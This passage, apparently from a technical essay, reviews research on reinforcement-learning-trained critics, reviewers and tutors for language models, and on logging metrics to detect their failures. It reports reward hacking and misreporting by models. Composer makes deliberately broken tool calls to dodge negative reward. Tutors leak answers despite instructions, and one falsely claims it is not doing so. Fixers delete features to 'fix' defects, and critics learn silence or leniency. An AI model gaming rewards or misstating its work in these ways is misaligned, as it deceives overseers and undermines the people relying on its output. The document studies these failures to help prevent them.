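Supervised training led to more repairs but also broke more working programs, and the two effects cancelled out. Reinforcement learning then added 28 passing programs, 10 from extra repairs and 18 from breaking fewer programs that already worked. Working programs broken by revision fell from 3.03% to 0.85% of all attempts. The conservative critics in the arithmetic experiment also spoiled fewer right answers, but didn't produce extra repairs.

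The trained critic and an untrained critic that could see the test results both reached a pass rate of 11.76%. With five rounds of revision, the trained critic raised the pass rate to 16.24%, about double the original. It also led the actor to rewrite its programs more thoroughly. The average similarity between original and revised code was 0.31, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model critiqued its own work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the revised programs were also slower, and 16.6% exceeded the time limit, up from 10.5% without a critic.

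### A similar shift in the critic's verdicts

Xie and colleagues measured the critic's judgement by averaging its F1 scores for passing and failing programs. An F1 score combines how many members of a class the critic identifies with how often it is right when it names that class. Supervised training raised the average from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 69.1.

That average combines two opposite changes. During reinforcement learning, the score for one class fell from 95.5 to 93.2, while the score for the other rose from 41.3 to 45.0. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher scores to passing programs, but the labels are probably swapped. Only about 8% of programs passed, and to score that high on such a rare class, a critic would have to be nearly perfect on failing programs too. With the labels reversed, and assuming the same mix of programs, the scores imply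 roughly the following verdicts.

| Verdicts | Supervised critic | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all programs endorsed | 6% | 14% |
| Share of passing programs endorsed | 37% | 63% |
| Share of failing programs challenged | 96% | 90% |
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 92% | 88% |

If this reconstruction is right, reinforcement learning made the critic more lenient, and it improved on passing programs but got worse on failing ones. Xi and colleagues saw the same pattern in arithmetic.

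It also fits the break-even calculation. From the same estimates, a push by the supervised critic led the actor to repair about 4% of failing programs and spoil about 61% of passing ones. The break-even point was therefore around 0.06, so endorsing was the better move for any program with more than a 6% chance of passing. After reinforcement learning, the two rates were about 6% and 29%. The critic challenged fewer working programs, and its challenges also did more good and less harm. (With only 65 passing programs, all of these figures are approximate.)

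### Why the programming critic did better

One possible reason is CTRL's supervised training, which taught the critic verdicts based on real test results, whereas Xi and colleagues filtered their examples only by whether the revision succeeded. When they re-ran CTRL as a baseline, they started from their own supervised critic, so they tested only CTRL's reinforcement learning step. It is hard to say how much CTRL's supervised training contributed. By itself, it left the pass rate no higher than with an untrained critic, and Xie and colleagues report no run that skips it.

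The low share of working programs probably also matters. CodeContests had 760 failing programs to repair and only 65 working ones that revision could break, whereas the arithmetic actor was right about two thirds of the time. Results from MBPP+, where most programs passed at the first attempt, support this explanation. The trained critic led to repairs in 2.4% of all attempts there and damage in 1.4%, while both figures were 3.5% with an untrained critic. The critic that had increased repairs on CodeContests therefore reduced them on MBPP+, much like the conservative critics in arithmetic. MBPP+ problems are also much easier than the ones the critic was trained on, so the share of working programs may not be the only cause.

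The task could also matter, though neither experiment tests this directly. An actor doing arithmetic may get the sum right on a second try regardless of the critique. In programming, a careless rewrite is less likely to make a failed program pass all its tests, so a successful revision is better evidence that the critique was useful.

Finally, the programming critic was about ten times larger than the 3B critics. Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues gave models of three sizes the test results and asked them to critique a 32B actor's programs. The 7B critic did not improve the pass rate, while the 14B critic raised it by 30% in relative terms and the 32B critic by 50%. Small critics may rarely give useful advice, even with the test results, and a revision-based reward would then have few good critiques to reinforce.

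Even the larger critic did not have an advantage in every setting. With GPT-4o as the actor, the critic raised the CodeContests pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, the pass rate was lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

### Results from 2026

Later experiments show that a small critic can learn much from outcomes alone on a different task. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B critic to advise a frozen agent partway through a task. They rewarded the critic only for the agent's final success or failure, with no example critiques and no reward for verdicts. On MuSiQue, whose questions require evidence from several passages, the agent's success rate was 21.6% without a critic, 23.3% with an untrained critic and 46.9% with the trained one. Another critic, trained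 on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, raised success there from 23.8% to 49.7%. A third, trained with an agent that had already been trained on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, raised that agent's success rate from 49.7% to 63.6%.

These results count against any general claim that outcome rewards fail without a separate reward for judgement. They do not contradict the arithmetic experiment, because these critics give no verdict and have no finished answer to protect. In most of the tests, the agent also decides when to ask for advice. Polezhaev and colleagues didn't measure whether the critics could tell good work from bad. They recommend the method for tasks with several steps and tools, and expect that the critic could learn to solve self-contained mathematics problems itself.

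Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's average success without a critique from the reward, which resembles the difference reward. They show that this subtraction doesn't change the expected update before clipping, in line with the argument in the previous section. In a trial on 20 tasks, the critic trained this way improved early but later fell behind the one trained on plain outcomes. They consider the trial too noisy to rank the two.

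Revision outcomes can also help correct noise in a direct reward for critiques. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) uses several revisions made with the same critique to estimate that critique's quality. With this correction, Qwen2.5-7B became better at both solving and critiquing mathematics problems.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest later comparison of critic rewards in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. They trained a single 9B model to write, critique and revise web pages, and used automated browser tests to check which requirements each page met. They varied only the critic's reward. The scores below are for revised pages on two benchmarks, and the first row shows the same loop without reinforcement learning.

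| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Correct verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement after revision only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Rewarding only the improvement gave the lowest score of the four trained models on WebRise but the second highest on WebGen-Bench. These results partly support Xi and colleagues. Teaching judgement first gave the best results on both benchmarks, but a revision-based reward on its own was not consistently worse than a reward for verdicts. How much the critic contributed to the gains over the untrained loop is unclear, because training also made the model better at writing and revising pages.

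Meng and colleagues also adapted Xi and colleagues' two-stage method to web pages, keeping the actor frozen as in the original. The adapted method scored 33.8 on WebRise, one point above the untrained loop, and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, 2.6 points below it.

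## Recognising a critic that pushes too much or stops pushing

A developer who tracks only the reward and the accuracy after revision can miss both failures, because either number can stay level while a critic goes from challenging a few answers to challenging most of them. Xi and colleagues could tell their conservative critics from their aggressive one only because they also logged other measurements.

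### What to log

Where an answer key or a test suite exists, a developer can get nearly all the necessary data from each training episode: whether the first answer was right, whether the critic pushed, whether the revised answer was right, and how much the actor changed. The push rate needs to be measured separately for right and wrong first answers, because a critic that challenges 40% of all answers could be excellent or useless, depending on which 40% it picks. The fix and damage rates show how often a push leads the actor to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the size of the edits shows how much of the original work the actor discards.

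The numbers in this table are invented. An actor answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and a critic comments on the same answers early and late in its training.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers challenged | 100 of 600 (17%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Wrong answers challenged | 200 of 400 (50%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 40 | 72 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 42 |
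| Judgement accuracy | 70% | 54% |
| Right after revision | 630 | 630 |

The 32 extra repairs exactly cancel the 32 extra spoiled answers, so the final-answer reward averages 0.63 at both points and does not push training to undo the change. The fix rate is also 20% and the damage rate 10% at both points, so a developer who logged those two rates as well as the reward would still see nothing wrong. Only the push rates and the judgement accuracy show that the critic now challenges most of the right answers.

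If the push rates stay the same while repairs, damage and edit sizes all grow, the critic is probably pushing harder without getting better at spotting errors. If both push rates fall together, it is ceasing to push. A critic whose judgement is improving challenges fewer right answers but keeps challenging the wrong ones.

These comparisons work best on a fixed set of first answers, so that any change comes from the critic. The developer also has to decide what counts as a push, because a critic can call an answer correct and still ask for changes, and the actor may act on the request and ignore the verdict. Logging the verdict and the request as separate fields is safer.

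### Push rates on right and wrong work

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both push rates for reviewers that had not been trained on revisions. They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the original benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of every label classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings and could run their own tests.

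In total, the models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (9%), so their main fault was leniency. More effort reduced it, with Claude Opus 5.5 accepting 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. In most of the 205 justified rejections, the reviewers identified the defect that the failing test checks. In most of the 27 false alarms, they objected to behaviour that the official fix shares. This suggests an easy check for a needless push, which is to see whether the complaint applies equally to a reference solution. If it does, it is probably not a reason to change the answer.

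Push rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 labels after rechecking them. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something the original request didn't require, so some of the apparent leniency may have been reasonable.

A critic's prompt can also produce a high push rate on right answers, without any training. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its specification. On the basic programming problems of MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no. When it also had to explain any rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 87.9% of them, and the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Other models changed less, and a few of the changes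 were in the opposite direction.

A critic's job is mostly to explain faults and suggest fixes, so it may push for changes far too often even before training. To measure the reward's effect, a developer needs to compare the trained critic's push rates with the untrained critic's under the same prompt. Reading a sample of the false rejections also helps. In nearly half of those that Jin and Chen classified across all five models, the model claimed a logic error that did not exist, and in another 14% it added a requirement that was not in the specification.

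### How a push breaks working code

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) examines what happens after a critic pushes for changes. Imbue, an AI company, built a pipeline in which an implementer agent wrote a patch, a reviewer agent commented on it, and a fixer agent changed the code in response. The fixer revises the work, as the actor does in other setups. Nobody trained the reviewer, so the study shows how a critic's pushing does harm but doesn't explain how training produces such a critic.

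Imbue ran the reviewer on 15 patches that already passed every test, and it raised issues on 8 of them. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two were about possible logic or runtime errors. After the fixer addressed the comments, one of the eight patches did worse than before. With so few cases, the true damage rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

In one patch to the web browser qutebrowser, the implementer had correctly fixed how the program read colour values, and the reviewer asked only for tests covering percentages and boundary values. The fixer added the tests but also rewrote the rounding code, which broke an existing test. It logged the failure as unrelated to its changes and finished. Checking the critique for false claims would not have revealed the problem, because the reviewer's request was reasonable, but counting the changed lines might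 have.

Imbue counted the lines changed by a fixer model in 64 trials on 16 tasks. The fixer was either Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet, and it saw either the full review, including its detailed reasoning, or a short summary.

| Fixer | Review shown | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
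| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

On one task, the summary led Sonnet to change four lines of source code, and the patch still passed 16 of its 17 tests. The full review described the same issues, but it led Sonnet to change 113 lines across eight files, and that patch passed only 8 tests. The extra detail here led a weaker fixer to rewrite more code, although developers usually want detail from a critic. A critic that looks harmless with a strong actor therefore needs a separate test with any weaker actor that will use it.

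The original instruction told the fixer to fix the issues the reviewer identified. Imbue tried softer versions that let the fixer skip issues it was not confident it could fix safely. All of them reduced Sonnet's excess edits and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. Imbue does not report how many useful repairs the softer wording may have prevented.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, gave Gemini models equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints about their answers to hard academic questions. With stronger instructions to stand firm, the models resisted more mistaken hints but also accepted fewer valid ones. Bui got a better balance by having the model record its claims and its confidence in each before it read the criticism.

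A more careful actor also changes which answers the reward encourages the critic to challenge. Suppose softer instructions lower the damage rate from 0.1 to 0.02 and the fix rate from 0.2 to 0.18. Under the final-answer reward, the break-even point rises from 0.67 to 0.90, so the critic now gains by challenging answers that are 85% likely to be right. Each needless push does less harm, but training will encourage more of them. A developer should therefore recheck the push rates after changing the actor's instructions.

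### Edits without a fault behind them

An agent may change code just because someone asked it to look for problems. In Wynter (2026), *Fixed or Deleted?*, three Claude models reviewed and repaired proposed changes to open-source projects. Five of the changes contained no defect, but the models usually edited the code anyway when working alone. When they worked from an external checker's findings instead, they made no code edits if the checker reported no problems. Wynter's company sells the checker, but the result for the models working alone does not depend on the checker's quality.

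Wynter's experiment also shows a way to inflate the fix rate. The largest model, working alone on 25 changes with planted defects, removed every defect in 80% of its 125 runs. But in 44 runs it did so by undoing part of the proposed feature, usually by deleting or emptying a file that the change had added. It repaired the code properly in only 45% of runs. A test that checks only for the defect would reward the critic for both outcomes, so large deletions should have a separate column.

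Edits that undo one another over several rounds are another useful sign, and detecting them requires no ground truth. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents ten times in a row to refactor small programs that were already clean. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, but the agents kept editing, in one case rewriting the equivalent of 31 times the original program before first stopping. Jiang and colleagues count the pieces of code that an agent adds and later removes, or deletes and later restores. A critic that keeps an actor making and undoing edits is probably requesting changes without finding faults.

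### The share of comments that lead to a change

Outside training, a developer rarely knows which pieces of work were correct before review. A common substitute is the share of review comments after which the author changes the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 52.7% for the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The share was 46% on code that Codex had written by itself and 53% on code written by people.

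OpenAI deliberately favoured precision, the share of comments that are correct, over recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. Its reasoning was that developers ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct. Rearranged, the formula says that a comment is worth making when:

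p > (checking + false alarm) ÷ (saved + false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 1 minute and a false alarm wastes 4 more. A bug that would waste 20 minutes if missed is worth reporting if it is at least about 21% likely to be real, while one that would waste 3 minutes must be about 71% likely. If missing a fault would waste less time than checking the comment, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. OpenAI gives trivial matters of style as an example. A revision-based reward doesn't account for the reader's time or penalise a push that changes nothing, which is one reason a critic trained on it may be much noisier than a person would accept.

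The figure of 52.7% shows that authors often act on the reviewer's comments. It does not show how many of the comments were correct. If authors act on a share a of the correct comments and a share b of the incorrect ones, then:

share leading to a change = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose two reviewers each write 100 comments. The first writes 60 correct comments, and authors act on 50 of them and on 3 of the 40 incorrect ones. The second writes only 30 correct comments, and authors act on 27 of them and on 26 of the 70 incorrect ones. The share of comments acted on is 53% for both reviewers, even though the second is much less accurate and more persuasive. If a developer used this share as a reward, a critic could raise it by sounding more certain.

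When the author is another model, b can be very high. In interactive coding sessions, Bui had a simulated user complain about work without naming a failing case, although the complaint was mistaken. Four Gemini models edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. A reviewer whose every comment was wrong could therefore exceed OpenAI's 52.7% if agents like these were its audience. For the two models with published figures, only 5.0% and 7.9% of the mistaken complaints led to broken requirements, so tests would miss most of the needless edits. (The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figure comes largely from human authors, though Codex often helped them make the change.)

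People reject more, but they also respond to things other than correctness. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source projects. Developers acted on 75.5% of the comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of the others, and including one was the strongest predictor of whether they acted on a comment. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 54.8% of Codex's. But 88.6% of the resolved Codex comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18.1% for Copilot, which commented much more on documentation and style. Ranking reviewers by the share of their comments that developers resolve may therefore reward the one that asks for easier changes.

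Counting resolved comments also misses some useful ones. Cynthia and colleagues call resolution an imperfect proxy for usefulness. They read 470 discussions under unresolved comments and found that in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved.

Even an accepted suggestion may not improve the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares suggestions by people and by AI agents across 300 projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI ones, and the adopted AI suggestions came with larger increases in code size and complexity.

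The share of comments that lead to a change also does not account for defects the reviewer leaves out. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest review agent tested found only about a third of the known defects. A reviewer can raise its share by commenting only on the most obvious faults, so the measure can encourage it to withhold comments as well as to be persuasive. By contrast, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tests for omissions by giving the review to a coding agent and checking whether the revised patch fixes problems that human reviewers had found. But it does not assess any additional comments, so a reviewer could add many needless ones and lose points only if they interfered with the repair.

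There is no easy replacement, because checking a comment is hard even for experts. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments by Codex at first and finding out only after an hour's work that they were right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments struggled too, partly because the code was not theirs. Trębacz lists changes by authors among the signals from deployment that can be used for evaluation and further training, but also warns of "over biasing towards what we can measure". One could at least estimate p by taking a random sample of comments that led to a change and checking each with a test that fails before the change and passes after it.

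### Silence in a deployed coding model

The clearest recent account of a model learning to hold back concerns a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cursor trains its model Composer on users' responses, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is not a critic, and the responses come from people rather than a second model, but its reward depends on those responses much as a critic's reward depends on another model's revisions.

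Part of Composer's reward came from its edits. Because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. An assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, so some of these questions were desirable. But nothing in the reward would eventually make an edit more attractive than another question, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop because it was monitoring the editing rate, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

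The difference reward has the same break-even point as the final-answer reward, so it gives a critic no more reason to hold back than the final-answer reward does, even though a push can earn −1 under it. A critic may also hold back in ways that a log of verdicts would not capture, such as asking the actor a question or advising it to "consider checking the details".

Composer's training had a second flaw that let the model avoid negative reward. Cursor's system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

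Many systems for training critics need to extract a verdict from each critique, and some critiques will not contain a readable one. If the developer drops those episodes, training makes failed critiques with readable verdicts less likely but does not discourage unreadable ones, so the share of unreadable verdicts can grow on the hardest problems. The log should therefore include the number of discarded episodes, split by whether the first answer was right.

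### Collapse to trivial edits in self-correction

Researchers had already seen models stop pushing for changes when revising their own answers without a critic. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of teaching Gemini 1.5 Flash to improve its answers to competition mathematics problems on a second attempt. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all problems.

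| Training | Right at first | Right at second | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own revisions | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on paired answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Both fine-tuned models were also trained on examples in which a right answer stayed right. The untrained model spoiled many right answers, and fine-tuning seems to have fixed this. But the model trained on paired answers never changed whether an answer was right or wrong, so its net change was zero. The other fine-tuned model had a net gain of only 0.4 points, though it still corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones. A developer could hardly tell from the net changes alone which model had stopped correcting itself.

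Kumar and colleagues also measured the edit distance between the two attempts, which is how much text must change to turn one into the other, relative to their combined length. Several of the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve this. It raised accuracy on both attempts but did not widen the gap between them, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers. This happens because a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct mistakes or by learning to give its best answer first and leave it alone, and the second is often easier to learn.

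The remedy, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus of α(R₁ − R₀), the difference reward multiplied by a constant α. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

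Subtracting R₀ has no effect on average when the actor is frozen, but it can matter here because the model being trained also writes the first answer. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1, so a wrong answer followed by a right one receives a reward of 1 + α, more than the 2 for two right answers. In principle, the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that it did, since its first attempts became more accurate.

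The later paper *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that one of SCoRe's safeguards, the extra penalty on the first attempt, caused small models' training to collapse, with the reward falling to zero. The paper suggests that these models were too poor at correcting themselves for the method to work.

*PAG* (2025) attributes SCoRe's tendency to repeat its first answer to the compulsory second attempt. Its model first judges its own answer and revises only if it finds the answer wrong, which removes the need for two training stages. When the model doesn't revise, the reason is easier to interpret because a developer can check its verdict, although a model that approved every answer would still never revise. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts, keeps two stages but changes the first. That stage samples several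 revisions of one shared first attempt and trains only the revisions, and the second stage trains both attempts together. Standard critic training similarly compares several critiques of the same answer.

### Telling silence from justified restraint

A falling push rate can be a good sign. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows two possible results of further training for the early critic in the first table. The fix rate stays at 20% and the damage rate at 10%.

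| | Starting critic | Restrained critic | Silent critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers challenged, of 600 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers challenged, of 400 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Share of all answers challenged | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| Repaired | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Spoiled | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Right after revision | 630 | 638 | 623 |

The overall push rate falls by the same amount for both critics, but the restrained critic has dropped only needless challenges, while the one going silent has also stopped challenging 50 wrong answers. The damage rate does not distinguish them, and the fix rate can mislead. A nearly silent critic may push only on blatant errors, which are easy to repair, so its fix rate can rise while it misses more faults. Both rates also become too noisy to use when there are only a handful of pushes.

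For work without an answer key, a developer can build a test set in which the right verdict is known. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) uses 37 official patches as correct controls and 34 patches with a necessary piece removed. A critic that is showing restraint approves the complete patches and challenges the incomplete ones, while one that has stopped raising objections approves both. The test set needs faulty work because a critic that approved everything would get a perfect score on correct work alone. The planted faults should also resemble the actor's usual mistakes, since a critic might notice a missing piece but overlook a subtle error in reasoning.

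Once a developer has found wrong answers that the critic approved, the next step is to read the critiques. In the study by Shen and colleagues, some of the reviews that accepted a wrong patch had named its defect. In such cases the critic found the fault. It may have approved the answer anyway because it rated the fault as unimportant, or because training had made approval less likely to be penalised than rejection.

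A further test is to have the critic object to answers it endorsed. The developer takes a sample of these answers, both right and wrong, asks the critic for its best objection to each, and lets the actor revise. This gives estimates of f and d for the cases in which the critic stays silent. If the forced objections lead the actor to repair many of the wrong answers and spoil few of the right ones, the actor is losing accuracy because of the critic's silence. If they lead to almost no repairs, the critic may be endorsing answers because the final-answer reward favours it, even when it rates them as probably wrong. Asking the critic separately for the probability that each answer is right, with no revision to follow, can help show whether it had detected the errors.

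## Preventing the critic from handing over the answer

A critic can also earn reward by solving the problem itself and giving the actor the answer. In the egg problem, it could write "the answer is 43" without mentioning the faulty multiplication, and the actor would only have to copy the number. The critic would get a reward of 1, the same as for a critique that finds the error. Most of the direct evidence about critics giving away answers comes from research on tutor models, which developers train on a student model's success much as they train critics on an actor's revisions.

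### When stating the answer pays

Suppose the critic is given a wrong answer. If it explains the error, the actor corrects the answer with probability f. If it states its own solution and the actor copies it, the revision is correct with probability s, the critic's chance of solving the problem. The critic therefore gets more reward on average by giving its solution whenever s exceeds f. For example, if f is 0.2 and s is 0.5, giving solutions instead of explanations raises its average reward from 0.2 to 0.5. This works because the actor retries the same problem with the critique still in view, as in standard critic training.

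Handover is harmless if only the final answer matters. A program that passes its tests is no worse because the critic wrote the crucial lines, although the developer has then trained a second coding model and might do better to use it directly. In tutoring, handover defeats the purpose because the student only practises copying. It also makes oversight harder, because a person who cannot solve a problem learns little from seeing two conflicting answers but could check a specific criticism, such as that six times eight is not 46. Handover is also a problem for developers who want to reuse a critic with stronger actors, since a copied answer is never better than the critic's own.

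### A penalty to balance against the reward

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a tutor, with a method that later work calls TutorRL. The student was a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On average, the student could solve about 25% of the mathematics problems alone, and the tutor could solve 66%. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student wrote eight solutions to the same problem with the whole conversation in view. A judge model also checked each conversation for leaked solutions and for poor teaching style. The reward was:

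reward = share of the student's solutions that are right − λ if the judge rejects the conversation

The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a different judge model counting the leaks.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
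| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the trained tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, even though its prompt prohibited revealing the answer. The student's solve rate rose to about 61%, close to the tutor's own 66%, which is roughly the result expected if the student was mostly copying.

Raising λ to 1.5 cut the leaks to 5.4% but also reduced the gain by 15 points. Among the settings in between, the tutor trained with λ = 1.0 leaked more often than the one trained with 0.75 and helped the student slightly less. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report one result for each setting, so the difference may just be variation between training runs, but it makes λ hard to choose.

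No single penalty suits every problem. Stating the solution raises the critic's reward by as much as it raises the student's solve rate, which might be 0.1 on an easy problem and close to 1 on a problem the student cannot solve from hints. If the judge caught every leak, a penalty of λ = 0.5 would discourage the critic from stating the solution on the easy problem but not on the hard one. If the judge caught only half the leaks, the expected penalty at λ = 1.5 would be 0.75, which is still too small for the hardest problems.

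Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a rejected conversation earned −1 regardless of how well the student did. The leak rate was 5.3%, about the same as with λ = 1.5, but the gain fell to 12.6 points, barely above the untrained tutor's. (A version that reasoned privately before each turn did better, with a gain of 20.5 points and leaks in 6.9% of conversations.)

A leak penalty also depends on someone recognising a leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one conversation with the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. The problem describes someone who meant to square a number on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The number was therefore 81, and the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor gives the student a wrong answer, saying that the correct result would have been 81, then claims that it is not giving the answer away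 and congratulates the student for repeating 81.

### Testing the student on a new problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noted that real learning would show up in a later test of whether the student could apply it elsewhere. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built a test on a new problem into the reward. They used the same student model, and one episode works as follows:

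1. The student attempts a variant of the problem 16 times without help.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the answer key.
3. The training system replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's own words.
4. The student attempts the variant 16 more times with only this transcript in view.
5. A judge model checks the conversation for factual errors and for handover.

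In one original problem, the student must find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The variant uses 34,034 instead, and the answer is 50. A student that wrote out the method for the original can reuse it on the variant, but having copied down 53 doesn't help.

If p₀ is the share of correct attempts before the conversation and p₁ the share afterwards, the learning gain is:

- (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) if p₁ is higher than p₀
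- p₁ − p₀ otherwise

A student that goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 7 has a gain of 0.1875 ÷ 0.75 = 0.25, which is a quarter of the improvement needed for a perfect score.

If the conversation fails either of the judge's two checks, the tutor receives −0.2, whatever the student learned. Otherwise the reward is the learning gain, with a discount on positive gains if the tutor's turns or private reasoning run too long. The tutor fails the handover check if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. It also fails if it gives away the decisive step in the form of a question. The tutor fails the correctness check if it says something false or leaves a student's error uncorrected, so the calculator conversation should have failed this check.

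Hiding the tutor's words did not prevent all reward hacking. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the part of the transcript that was not hidden. They also saw tutors make empty remarks and get rewarded for progress the student made unaided. The final correctness gate rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates the answer or makes no attempt to teach.

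### Equal gains with twice as much handover

Macina and colleagues then removed one component at a time while training a 4-billion-parameter tutor, and tested each version on 494 new problems. The last column shows how often an independent scoring model scored the tutor's next turn higher than the human teacher's in existing tutoring dialogues.

| Training | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
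|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Student tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, handover doubled while the learning gain barely changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, mostly overlap. The 13% in the last row is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's turns reached the student empty, and an empty turn cannot give away the answer.

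Macina and colleagues explain the result by saying that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Under their test, stating the solution no longer raises the learning gain, but doesn't lower it either. Reinforcement learning weakens a behaviour only when that behaviour scores worse than the alternatives, so training doesn't weaken the habit in a tutor that starts out with it.

The principle is sound, but it may not fully explain this case, because it assumes that the tutor tended to hand over the solution before training. The untrained 4B model did so in 17% of conversations, but 70% of its turns were empty because its reasoning exceeded the token limit, so its real tendency is unknown. Other untrained Qwen models give mixed evidence. A 14B model from an earlier generation handed over the solution 98% of the time, while a 9B model from the tutor's generation did so 23% of the time,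 which is also an underestimate because a fifth of its turns were empty.

If the 4B model resembled the 9B one, training must have increased handover, and the length discount is one possible cause. The tutor trained without the gates averaged 398 tokens of private reasoning per turn, compared with 544 under the full method, and the discount begins at 512. Giving the answer may take less reasoning than guiding the student to it. The learning gains in the table do not include this discount, so equal gains do not prove that the rewards were equal.

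The version tested on the original problem handed over the solution in 47% of conversations, even with its gates in place. In that test, an answer that the student has repeated in its own words is directly useful, so handing it over is rewarded again, and the gates apparently did not catch enough of these cases. Both the gates and the new problem therefore seem to reduce handover. These differences are only suggestive, because the comparison covers one model size and one training run per version.

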